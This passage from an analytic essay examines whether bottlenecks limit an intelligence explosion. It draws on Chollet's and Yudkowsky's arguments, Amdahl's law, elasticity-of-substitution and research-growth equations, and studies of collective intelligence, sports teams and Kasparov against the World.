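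That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how the experts judged the discoveries. Suppose each decade's discoveries double what people can do in some field. Experts who judge a discovery by how much it improved on what came before, in relative terms, will rate every decade about the same, so their ratings will stay flat while ability grows exponentially. If the experts used an absolute standard, Chollet's reading is the better one, but it isn't obvious what absolute standard could compare quantum mechanics with gene editing.

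Suppose Chollet is right about science anyway. If steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, each doubling of resources produces about one more unit of progress. Say research effort doubles every 20 years, so that science advances one unit in that time. If AI systems made effective research effort double every year, science would advance one unit a year, 20 times as fast. Chollet needs a reason why effort couldn't grow that quickly, and he offers several sources of friction. Researchers spend more time communicating as their numbers grow. Newcomers to a field like quantum mechanics must learn a huge amount before they can contribute. New experiments need ever more expensive equipment, because scientists have already run the easy ones.

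In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky agrees that progress in science has been roughly linear in recent history. He blames human bureaucracies and the need for each newborn human to learn from scratch, whereas software could copy the knowledge. He also thinks the world economy has kept growing exponentially, and did not run out of wheat in the year 1200, because intelligent agents deliberately work around bottlenecks.

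World economic output refutes Chollet's general law that recursively self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". The economy has grown exponentially even though its many parts have to keep up with one another. But exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. An economy that grows at three per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Economic growth also came from many parts improving together, so it doesn't show what happens when one part improves much faster than the rest.

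Copying knowledge would plausibly remove the need to train newcomers, and perhaps some of the time spent communicating. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that it would make a particle accelerator cheaper or a clinical trial quicker. He seems to accept that such constraints would matter a great deal, since he guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fifty times. So a modest version of the rate limit still stands, which claims that slow inputs from outside would absorb much of the gain. How much they would absorb is an empirical question, and the answer may be quite different for AI research, which happens largely on computers, than for medicine.

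The debate continues, with more attention to what AI developers do. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* holds that recursive self-improvement would require the loop to be closed, to amplify itself and to keep running without losing efficiency. It predicts that AI models will become central to AI development but that friction will undermine all of these conditions, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This is close to Chollet's position, but *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts major, socially destabilising changes within a few years, so a rate limit of this sort isn't very reassuring.

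On the other side, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines data, which many people expect to run short. An AI might need millions of records of people doing each kind of job, and collecting these could take years or decades. Forethought looked for reasons why this would stop progress from accelerating and ended up sceptical that it would, although it does expect a delay. Both pieces treat friction as a real obstacle but disagree about whether progress speeds up despite it. Either is possible, because a process slowed by a bottleneck can still get faster every year.

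### Civilisation as the improving system

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to emerge from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain. Chollet makes a similar proposal about civilisation. He writes that our brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", and that this system has been improving itself for a long time.

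These are changes of unit, and we can't infer from them alone how fast the larger unit will improve. Heylighen makes a big concession when he grants that advances in single systems also benefit the network. If better AI makes the network more capable, and a more capable network builds better AI, the result is the kind of feedback loop I. J. Good described, with people and institutions included. Heylighen gives reasons to doubt that an isolated AI could undergo an intelligence explosion, but no comparable reasons to doubt that the network could.

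Chollet goes further and makes a claim about speed. He argues that "better brains" will not qualitatively change how civilisation improves, any more than earlier intelligence-enhancing technologies did, because our ability to design AI lies mostly in our shared tools and brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". But even if an ability lies mostly in the tools, the people using them can still be the bottleneck. A navigation team uses charts and compasses to find a ship's position, but if the person plotting it takes ten minutes to draw three lines, the rest of the team has to wait.

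Yudkowsky finds the claim about brains startling, and he has a good answer to the comparison with earlier technologies. Many processes feed on their own results, and they run at very different speeds. In a nuclear weapon, neutrons release more neutrons, and this chain reaction finishes in less time than a human neuron takes to fire. Civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years, but we can therefore infer very little from that about how fast it would improve with much faster components.

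The economist Robin Hanson had made a version of this point to Chalmers. He argued that an eventual rise to far greater intelligence would be unsurprising, since average IQ scores are already rising and culture is already developing. Chalmers replied that at three IQ points per decade, scores would rise by about 90 points in three centuries, a large gain but far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. He also saw little reason to think that economic and cultural growth would close that gap within centuries. Both men were willing to talk about the intelligence of a whole community, but doing so did not resolve their disagreement about how fast it grows.

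### Chollet's later work

In 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched an AI laboratory called Ndea. Its launch statement says that the acceleration of science now "hinges on one factor: AI capable of independent invention and discovery". According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, the intended system would solve problems by assembling small programs from a library, and would improve itself through experience by adding new building blocks to the library as it discovered them. Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia*, a news report on the launch, says the founders are aiming for AI that keeps improving on its own with "no bottlenecks in sight". According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of a more recent interview, he thinks artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030 and wants to take humans out of the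 loop of continuous improvement.

A laboratory's launch statement is partly advertising, and none of this strictly contradicts a rate limit. Chollet always said that self-improvement was real, and a system could improve itself steadily for decades without exploding. The statement is harder to reconcile with his 2017 view that better brains would make no qualitative difference to progress. If faster science now depends on a machine that can invent things, then progress is held back by a lack of thinking ability.

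Chollet still thinks there is a limit to how intelligent a system can be, however. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a recent post in which he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means how efficiently a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations. He compares improving this efficiency to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further polishing hardly matters. Chollet thinks humans are already close to that point. Machines will have more speed, memory and recall, but he argues that people can mostly get those from external tools.

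There may well be a bound on how efficiently a mind can learn from each example, but it would limit much less than it seems to. An engine can't turn more than all of its fuel's energy into work, but people can still build bigger engines. Similarly, two minds could learn equally efficiently from each example while one of them studied a million times as many.

Towell concentrates on the external tools. He argues that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about their relationships a few at a time. His example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists had worked on that problem for decades with computers and every other tool they had. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool, and that biologists now use it much as a navigator uses a chart. That answer would be reasonable and in the spirit of Hutchins, but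 it means that biologists with AlphaFold can do far more than they could before, although their own brains are no closer to the bound.

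## How a system's performance depends on its components

How much a slow component holds back a faster one depends on how the two combine. For simple combinations, a little arithmetic is enough to work it out.

### Sums, best members and weakest links

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine. In an *additive* task, such as a tug-of-war, the contributions add up. In a *disjunctive* task, one success is enough, so the group can do as well as its best member. If three lookouts watch for rocks, only one has to spot a rock. In a *conjunctive* task, everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member determines the result, as when climbers on one rope go at the pace of the slowest.

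Suppose three people have abilities of 2, 4 and 6 at some task. The table shows what they achieve together and how that changes if one of them improves.

| Task | At the start | Strongest goes from 6 to 60 | Weakest goes from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 12 | 66 | 14 |
| Disjunctive | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Conjunctive | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Making the strongest person ten times as able multiplies the result by ten in a disjunctive task and does nothing in a conjunctive one.

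These figures are what a group could achieve, and real groups often fall short. *Task performance*, a set of teaching notes on the scheme, adds that a disjunctive group needs to recognise its best member. The lookout who saw the rock doesn't help if the officer believes the other two. A weak member also does less harm when the group can divide the task and give him the easiest part.

*The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, criticises classifications like Steiner's as too broad. For example, the category of "intellective" tasks covers both crosswords and algebra, which differ in ways that could affect how well a group does. AI research includes more than one of Steiner's types. Finding a good idea is mostly disjunctive, since only one researcher has to have it. The training run that tests the idea is closer to conjunctive, because bad data or a faulty program can ruin the run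 even if the idea is good.

Economists have a less drastic version of the weakest link. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest case, expected output is proportional to the product of the workers' reliabilities. If ten workers each get their task right 95 per cent of the time, the job succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Making one of them perfect raises this to 63 per cent. If the other nine were already perfect, the same improvement would raise it from 95 to 100 per cent. Improving one component therefore helps more when the others are good, which Kremer uses to explain why highly skilled workers tend to work together.

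### Time that faster thinking cannot save

For the speed of research, the most useful formula comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was writing about computers that split a job among many processors. Some of the work has to happen in sequence, and extra processors do nothing for that part. Engineers later condensed the argument into *Amdahl's law*. If a share *s* of the original time can't be shortened and the rest goes *N* times as fast, then

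speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

A research cycle might consist of 60 hours of thinking followed by 40 hours of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the thinking takes 6 hours and the cycle takes 46, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if they think infinitely fast, they still wait 40 hours, which limits the speedup to a factor of 2.5. If they think ten times as fast and also choose their experiments well enough to need only half as many, the cycle takes 26 hours. Research then goes 3.8 times as fast, which is more than faster thinking alone could achieve.

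The 60 hours of thinking and 40 hours of experiments are assumptions, and so is the idea that one follows the other. If the researchers already did their thinking while earlier experiments ran, the original cycle would take only 60 hours. Infinitely fast thinking would cut that to 40, a speedup of only 1.5 times. But faster thinkers could instead keep the 100-hour cycle and do what used to be 600 hours of thinking between experiments. Builders of parallel computers made a similar objection to Amdahl's law in the 1980s, because people who get more processors usually run bigger problems. By that measure, the cycle contains 6.4 times as much work. The researchers wouldn't necessarily learn 6.4 times as much, because the 600th hour of thought about the same results is probably worth less than the first.

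Yudkowsky guesses in the MIRI reply that brains 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress 50 times. For Amdahl's law to give 50, *s*, the share of the work that cannot be sped up, must be about 0.019, or 1.9 per cent. The overall speedup is extremely sensitive to this share. If it were 10 per cent, the same brains would speed up progress just under 10 times, and at 40 per cent, as in the research cycle, about 2.5 times.

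Yudkowsky also guesses that adding processors 1,000 times as fast to today's research would speed it up by "at most a factor of 5". This is hard to reconcile with his first guess. If thinking took up 98.1 per cent of research time, faster computers could save at most the other 1.9 per cent, a speed-up of about 1.02, and he presumably expects much more than that. The mismatch arises because he doesn't treat these shares as fixed. He expects the sped-up researchers to use more thought to make up for fewer machine-hours, by running less ambitious experiments that finish sooner and use less computing power. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this substitution.

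### Inputs that can replace one another

Economists call two inputs *complements* if a system needs them together, and *substitutes* if more of one can replace some of the other. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures where a pair of inputs lies between these extremes. If one input becomes one per cent more expensive relative to the other, a producer who wants the same output at the lowest cost will change the ratio between them by σ per cent. When σ is low, the producer has to keep using them in nearly the same proportions.

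The standard formula assumes that σ stays the same whatever the amounts. Say a system has two equally weighted components, one with strength *x* and the other fixed at 1. Its output is

(½*x*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the output is 2/(1 + 1/*x*). Making the component ten times better raises output to 2/1.1, or about 1.8 times the original, and no further improvement can raise it above 2. With σ = 2, ρ is ½ and the same tenfold improvement raises output to about 4.3 times the original. Output then keeps growing without limit as the component improves.

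| Elasticity of substitution | Component 10 times better | 100 times better | 1,000 times better | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

As σ falls towards zero, the output approaches that of the weaker component, as in Steiner's conjunctive task. As σ grows very large, the output approaches the plain average of the two components, as in an additive task. The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law when half the work cannot be sped up.

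When the elasticity is below 1, output is bounded as long as one input stays fixed, but the bound can be very high. In the table, the bound at an elasticity of 0.9 is 512 times the original output, so a system could improve a great deal before getting close to it. Treating 1 as the dividing line between bottleneck and no bottleneck, as people often do, can therefore mislead. The bound also depends on the weights. If σ is 0.5 but the fixed component has a weight of 2 per cent, the bound is 50 times the original output. We therefore can't judge how serious a bottleneck is just from knowing that the inputs are complements.

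Two obvious components of AI research are researchers' thinking and the computing power for experiments. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whether more thinking can make up for limited computing power depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or must run them at the scale of the largest models, and the available data don't show which is the case.

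### When the output improves the component

So far somebody else has improved the component. In an intelligence explosion, the system's output is better AI, which then becomes a component of the next round. The economist Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for technological progress in 1995, and recent work on self-improving AI builds on it. Let *A* be the capability of AI and *S* the research effort of the whole system that improves it. The equation is

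growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double the growth rate. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements get as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.25, the same effort produces half the growth rate once capability is 16 times as high.

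Since the AI does some of the research, *S* rises with *A*. Suppose it rises as *A*^α. Then the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(αλ − β), and there are three cases:

- If αλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement come sooner, and growth accelerates.
- If αλ equals β, growth is exponential.
- If αλ is less than β, capability still rises, but its growth rate keeps falling.

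Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this loop. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If doubling the algorithms' efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and they do all the work, α is 1 and growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Growth may not accelerate if extra researchers mostly get in one another's way or ideas run out quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for such reasons, Good's explosion may not follow even if AI does all the research.

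Distributed cognition mainly affects α, which depends on how much the whole system's research effort rises when one component improves. α needn't be constant. In the two-component formula, when the components start out equal, a one per cent improvement in one raises output by half a per cent, so α starts at 0.5 whatever the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, α equals 1/(1 + *A*), where *A* is the AI's level and starts at 1. α therefore falls as the AI improves, because the other component increasingly holds the system back. With an elasticity of 2, α rises towards 1 as the AI improves.

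The next table shows the loop in both cases, and in a third case where other components hold *S* constant. It assumes that λ is 1, β is 0.25, and capability starts out growing fast enough to double in a year. The first five rows give the growth rate as a multiple of the starting rate. The numbers are invented to show how the equation behaves.

| Capability | Research effort constant | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
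|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.02 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 9.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 47.3 |
| Years to reach 1,000 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

If capability kept doubling every year, it would reach 1,000 in about ten years. With an elasticity of 2, it would reach 1,000 in just over three years and become infinite in the equation about two weeks later. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth accelerates until capability has tripled, then slows.

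At the start, the middle column looks like the right-hand one. Someone who measured α during the first few months would find αλ greater than β in both, and could predict an explosion that never happens in the middle column. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". For example, training a model might require two steps that each use compute, with AI helping to improve only one. Once that step uses almost no compute, improving it further hardly changes the total. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of these researchers list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

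### A bottleneck without a ceiling

The case of constant research effort separates the rate limit from the level limit most clearly. If *S* doesn't change, the equation becomes

rate of change of *A* = *c* × *A*^(1 − β)

with *c* constant. For positive β, the solution is that *A*^β increases by the same amount every year, so in the long run *A* grows as *t*^(1/β), where *t* is time. With β at 0.25 this is the fourth power of time. With β at 2 it is the square root, and each doubling of capability takes the system four times as long to reach as the one before. Both curves eventually pass any level you care to name.

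A complete bottleneck on research effort would stop an intelligence explosion, but it would not limit how capable AI can become. If better AI adds nothing to the research that produces the next AI, the people and machines already doing that research still make progress, though it slows relative to what they have already achieved. The bottleneck is therefore a real objection to takeoff in weeks, but it does not support Chollet's hard limit.

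That doesn't prove there is no ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that equations of this kind can't produce a ceiling from diminishing returns because of the mathematical form economists chose for them. Each doubling of capability cuts the growth rate by the same factor. If returns instead shrank to nothing at some level, capability would level off there. For exponential growth, this can be modeled by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − *A*/*K*), so that growth stops when capability *A* reaches the ceiling *K*. Physical limits on chips or on learning algorithms might work like this, but estimating *K* would require evidence about those limits.

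A bottleneck can also set a ceiling if it restricts what a better algorithm can do, and not merely how quickly researchers find it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. In one example, if compute stays at 100 units, improving the algorithms from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, and further improvements add nothing. Doubling compute to 200 would raise the ceiling to 40,000. The example has some basis, since algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs more than small ones. But Cunningham and colleagues think this may be because laboratories kept getting more compute and so looked for algorithms that suited it. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that did more with small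 runs.

Some apparent limits on AI performance result only from the scale used to measure it. Ord compares the percentage of tasks an AI gets right, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, with the time it works between mistakes, which can grow without limit. Anyone claiming that capability has a maximum level therefore needs a measure on which reaching that maximum would matter.

### The time one round takes

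These equations also assume that every improvement feeds back at once. In practice, somebody has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this loop the *generation time* and shows that whether growth can become infinite in a finite time depends on it. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers, now running on the faster machines, finish the next in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

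If no round can take less than a month, perhaps because it takes that long to make and install the hardware, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1,000 every ten months, instead of reaching a singularity. This limits the rate of growth, but not enough to be reassuring. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and that growth could therefore accelerate for a while, settle into a much faster exponential than today's, and only later approach some ceiling.

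### Changing the other components

Most of these bounds hold the other components fixed, but better AI may help finance or improve those components. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises output, the extra output finances more research, and progress in one field of research helps others. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. This result holds when bottlenecks are added, provided that automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The forecast depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the mechanism is sound. In the elasticity formula, if both components become ten times better, output rises tenfold for every value of σ.

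People can also redesign a system, as the Palau's crew did after the gyrocompass failed, and this changes the formula. An elasticity of substitution summarises the methods that people know at the time. Before anyone could simulate a car crash, an engineer with more computing power still had to wreck as many cars to test a design. With good simulations, computing power replaces some of the cars, and the elasticity between the two goes up. Finding ways to change σ, α and the shares of time is a large part of what good researchers do, but all of these equations take them as given. The equations therefore don't cover whether a more capable AI would find such replacements in its own research, or how quickly.

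## Whether abler members make abler groups

Researchers have studied groups of people more than any other distributed system, so groups are a natural place to look for how much a system gains when its parts improve. The best-known result comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), which reported that a group's general ability depends only weakly on its members' intelligence. Other psychologists dispute both the measurement and the conclusion, and older studies of teams suggest that members' ability matters more.

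### One score for a group

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists think they can measure general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed. Each member also took an intelligence test alone, and at the end every group played checkers against a computer.

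The researchers used *factor analysis* to combine the five scores into one. It starts with the correlation between each pair of tasks, a number from −1 to 1 that is zero when one score doesn't help predict the other. The ten correlations averaged 0.28. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of the variation between groups as possible. This sum is the first factor, which Woolley and colleagues call *c*, for collective intelligence.

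If the five tasks had nothing to do with one another, a single factor could capture only about a fifth of the variation. If every pair had the same correlation *r*, the first factor would capture

(1 + 4*r*) / 5

which is 42 per cent when *r* is 0.28. The real figure was 43 per cent, and the next factor captured 18. That is within the range psychologists usually find for individual intelligence tests.

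A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. Its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18 with that result, too small to distinguish from zero with 40 groups. A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, used an architectural design problem instead of checkers and had similar results. Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. *c* correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores.

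The researchers also gave the design problem to 63 people working alone. Their intelligence predicted their results with a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the average intelligence of a group. These figures are compatible with intelligence being just as useful in a group, because averages vary less than individuals do. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among individuals, it has one of about 8.7 among the averages of randomly chosen groups of three. Suppose that an extra point of IQ, whether in an individual's score or a group's average, improves the design by the same amount, and that everything else that affects the result varies as much as before. The correlation would still fall from 0.33 to about 0.20.

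### The dispute over the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017) re-examined six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and concluded that the general factor explains little of the variation on many of the tasks. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, for example, the factor explained about 53 per cent of the variation on the visual puzzles but only 10 per cent on brainstorming, according to figures collected by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) in *g versus c*.

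Crede and Howardson also suspected that some of the correlation between tasks reflected effort rather than ability, since a group that makes little effort will do badly at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support this interpretation. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Crede says that group performance depends on too many things, such as leadership and communication, for one general factor to predict it.

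Outside researchers have had trouble finding the factor. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, studied 86 groups that communicated through computers and concluded that no collective intelligence factor emerged. Their first factor captured 42 per cent of the variation, almost the same as in the original study. But they used only three tasks, so their first factor would have captured about a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

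Bates and Gupta (2016) ran three studies with 106 groups in total for *Smart groups of smart people*. They found a general factor but thought it was just the members' own intelligence. According to Rowe and colleagues, the members' average IQ accounted for over 80 per cent of the variation in the groups' test scores, and the estimated link between individual and group intelligence was "indistinguishable from 100%".

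This result is hard to reconcile with the original one, but the tasks may explain part of the difference. Several of Bates and Gupta's tasks came from established intelligence tests, and those tasks had the strongest correlations with one another. Members' IQ will predict a group's score better if the group's task resembles an IQ test. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the first study by Woolley and colleagues, the groups' scores on visual puzzles had a correlation of only 0.19 with their members' average scores on much the same kind of puzzle. With 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5.

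Small samples are a problem throughout this research. Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples and calculated that about 80 per cent had too few groups to detect the expected relationships reliably. They also noticed that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely.

The largest analysis supporting the factor also comes from this group of researchers. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The collaboration process predicted it best, followed by members' individual skill and then group composition. A Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), describes process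 as about twice as important as skill.

"Important" here means useful for predicting which groups will score higher. That depends on how much the groups differ in each factor, as well as on how strongly the factor affects scores. Suppose every group in a sample had equally skilled members, but some cooperated well and others badly. Cooperation would then predict which groups scored higher and skill would not, even if doubling everyone's skill would have doubled every group's score. The result from Riedl and colleagues is good evidence that cooperation varies a lot between groups and that this variation affects their scores. It doesn't show that a large increase in skill would raise scores less than a large improvement in cooperation.

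The evidence about which social factors matter is also less settled than the original study suggested. *High-performing teams*, a later study of 85 university students, found no significant relationship between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women in the group. Eighty-five students make too few groups to rule such relationships out. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that most people score near the top of the eye-photograph test, so the test may not separate them well.

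### Ability and performance in teams

Psychologists compared team members' ability with team performance long before anyone proposed a collective intelligence factor. Three meta-analyses combine these studies: Devine and Philips (2001), Stewart (2006) and Bell (2007). Rowe and colleagues put the average correlation between members' average intelligence and team performance at 0.28 across the three, with a margin of a few hundredths either way.

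A correlation of 0.28 means that members' ability accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in team performance. A manager who chose between two random teams by their members' ability alone would pick the better performer about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance (assuming ability and performance both follow a bell curve).

| Evidence | Predictor | Correlation with performance |
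|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, 40 groups playing checkers | *c* score | 0.52 |
| Woolley and colleagues, 40 groups playing checkers | members' average intelligence | 0.18 |
| Rowe and colleagues, 857 groups pooled | *c* score | 0.26 |
| Rowe and colleagues, 366 groups pooled | members' average intelligence | 0.06 |
| Three earlier meta-analyses | members' average intelligence | 0.28 |
| LePine and colleagues, 138 studies | quality of teamwork | 0.27 |

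The figure in the fourth row, 0.06, is much lower than the one in the fifth. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the plausible range for the 0.06 reaches only to 0.20. Rowe and colleagues suspect the cause is how the studies were done. The studies used different tests for individuals and for groups, and in at least one of them many participants may have scored close to the maximum on the individual test, which would hide differences between them. Most of the tasks were also short and artificial. It seems sensible to give more weight to the older and much larger body of work, in which ability and good teamwork predict performance about equally well.

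Bell (2007), in *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, found that in laboratory studies a team's performance was related to the ability of both its weakest and its strongest member. This doesn't show that both matter, because groups with an abler weakest member tend to have an abler strongest member too. Rowe and colleagues add that in Bell's analysis, the relationship between intelligence and performance differed little or not at all across Steiner's task types, which makes it harder to predict a group's gains from the type of task alone. This is probably because real tasks mix the types and teams adapt. For instance, *Smart or Diverse Start-up Teams?* argues that a new company can do well with members of mixed ability if it gives the mundane work to the less able and the harder thinking to the others.

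A bigger obstacle to applying these studies to AI is that they mostly compare systems in which many components are better at once, since a team with a higher average usually has several better members. The argument for a limit is about a system in which only one component improves. Looking at the cleverest member's score comes closer to testing this, but it can't settle the matter either, because groups with a very clever member also tend to have a high average. In the two studies by Woolley and colleagues, the correlations between the highest score and the average were 0.73 and 0.62.

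### When more talent seems to hurt

Professional sport offers a more direct test, since a team can add a star and keep most of its other players. In 2014 the organisational researcher Roderick Swaab and colleagues reported a "too-much-talent effect". Football and basketball teams with a larger share of top players did better up to a point, beyond which a larger share was associated with worse results. They found no such downturn in baseball. They proposed that stars who compete for status coordinate badly, which matters in football and basketball because players depend on one another from moment to moment, whereas baseball players mostly bat and pitch one at a time. Basketball teams with too many stars did coordinate less well, which fits this explanation.

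If they are right, a stronger component can make a whole system worse, which is a more serious problem than a bottleneck. But their evidence for a downturn came from fitting curves that rise and then fall, and such a curve can show a peak where there isn't one. Take five imaginary basketball teams:

| Share of top players | Games won | Best-fitting parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 45 | 42.9 |
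| 40% | 50 | 50.4 |
| 60% | 52 | 53.5 |
| 80% | 53 | 52.2 |

In this example, each extra star adds wins, but fewer than the one before. A parabola that rises and levels off must then fall, so the fitted curve peaks at about 64 per cent and then declines.

In 2021 Bartosz Gula and colleagues reanalysed the basketball results and found no point at which more talent became harmful; at most, the benefit levelled off. We should expect this because five players share one ball, so a fifth great scorer can't add as much as the first, even if all five get on perfectly. The reanalysis did not cover football, so too much talent may still be harmful there.

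### Kasparov against the World

A chess game allows a different comparison, between a large organised group and one very strong player. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began an internet game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They discussed the position on a forum, four young players recommended moves, and everybody voted. Each side had a day for each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

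The World played far better than nearly all of its members could have played alone. On the tenth move it surprised Kasparov with a new idea from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of its four advisers. He said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. The organisation clearly added a great deal, but not enough to make up for Kasparov's greater strength, even though the World outnumbered him thousands to one.

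Pooling votes works very well on some problems. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosinski and colleagues in which people took an IQ test alone and scored 122 on average. The researchers then formed random sets of 12 people and used the most common answer to each question as the set's answer. The sets scored the equivalent of 145, though their members had never spoken to one another. This method works only if the right answer is more popular than any particular wrong one. In a difficult chess position, most voters may prefer the same natural but mistaken move, and adding voters then makes the group more likely to choose it. Late in the game, the World voted for a move that Krush and the forum's most dedicated analysts had advised against.

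One game isn't enough to show how often an expert beats a crowd, and Kasparov had the small advantage of moving first. He also drew on centuries of published chess analysis, but the World team had access to it too, and he used it better than all its members combined. His win counts against the idea that a single agent can never match an organised group. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a strong player joins a group. If Kasparov had played for the World, his strength would have helped only as far as the voters followed his advice.

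### The narrow range of human ability

This evidence supports the premise that stronger components usually make stronger systems, though how much stronger depends on the task and on how the group organises itself. But people differ from one another much less than a future AI system might differ from a person, which affects what we can infer from the correlations.

The correlation between ability and performance depends on how much ability varies among the teams studied. Suppose each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to a team's performance, and the correlation is 0.28. If the teams' ability varied ten times as widely and nothing else changed, the correlation would be about 0.95. The low correlations in human studies are therefore compatible with very large gains from very large increases in ability.

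The linear relationship is only an assumption, however, and some evidence counts against it. Rowe and colleagues report that in Bell's meta-analysis, ability mattered more in teams with low average intelligence than in teams with high average intelligence. If that trend continued, even an enormous increase in ability might add little to a team's performance.

The two-component formula for a system's output shows why studies of human groups can't distinguish between these possibilities. If one component gets 10 per cent better while the other stays the same, output rises by 4.8 per cent when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 4.9 per cent when it is 2, a difference too small for any study of human teams to detect. If the component gets 1,000 times better, output only doubles in the first case but rises 266-fold in the second. Two kinds of team could therefore look identical in every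 experiment with human members, yet one could gain over a hundred times as much as the other from a much stronger machine.

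## Stronger models in human-machine teams and agent systems

Chess programs and language models have improved much more than any human team member could, while the people working with them are about as able as before.

### Two amateurs with three computers

In June 2005 the chess server Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help, including computers and other people. With four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster using a computer. Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won the event under the name ZackS.

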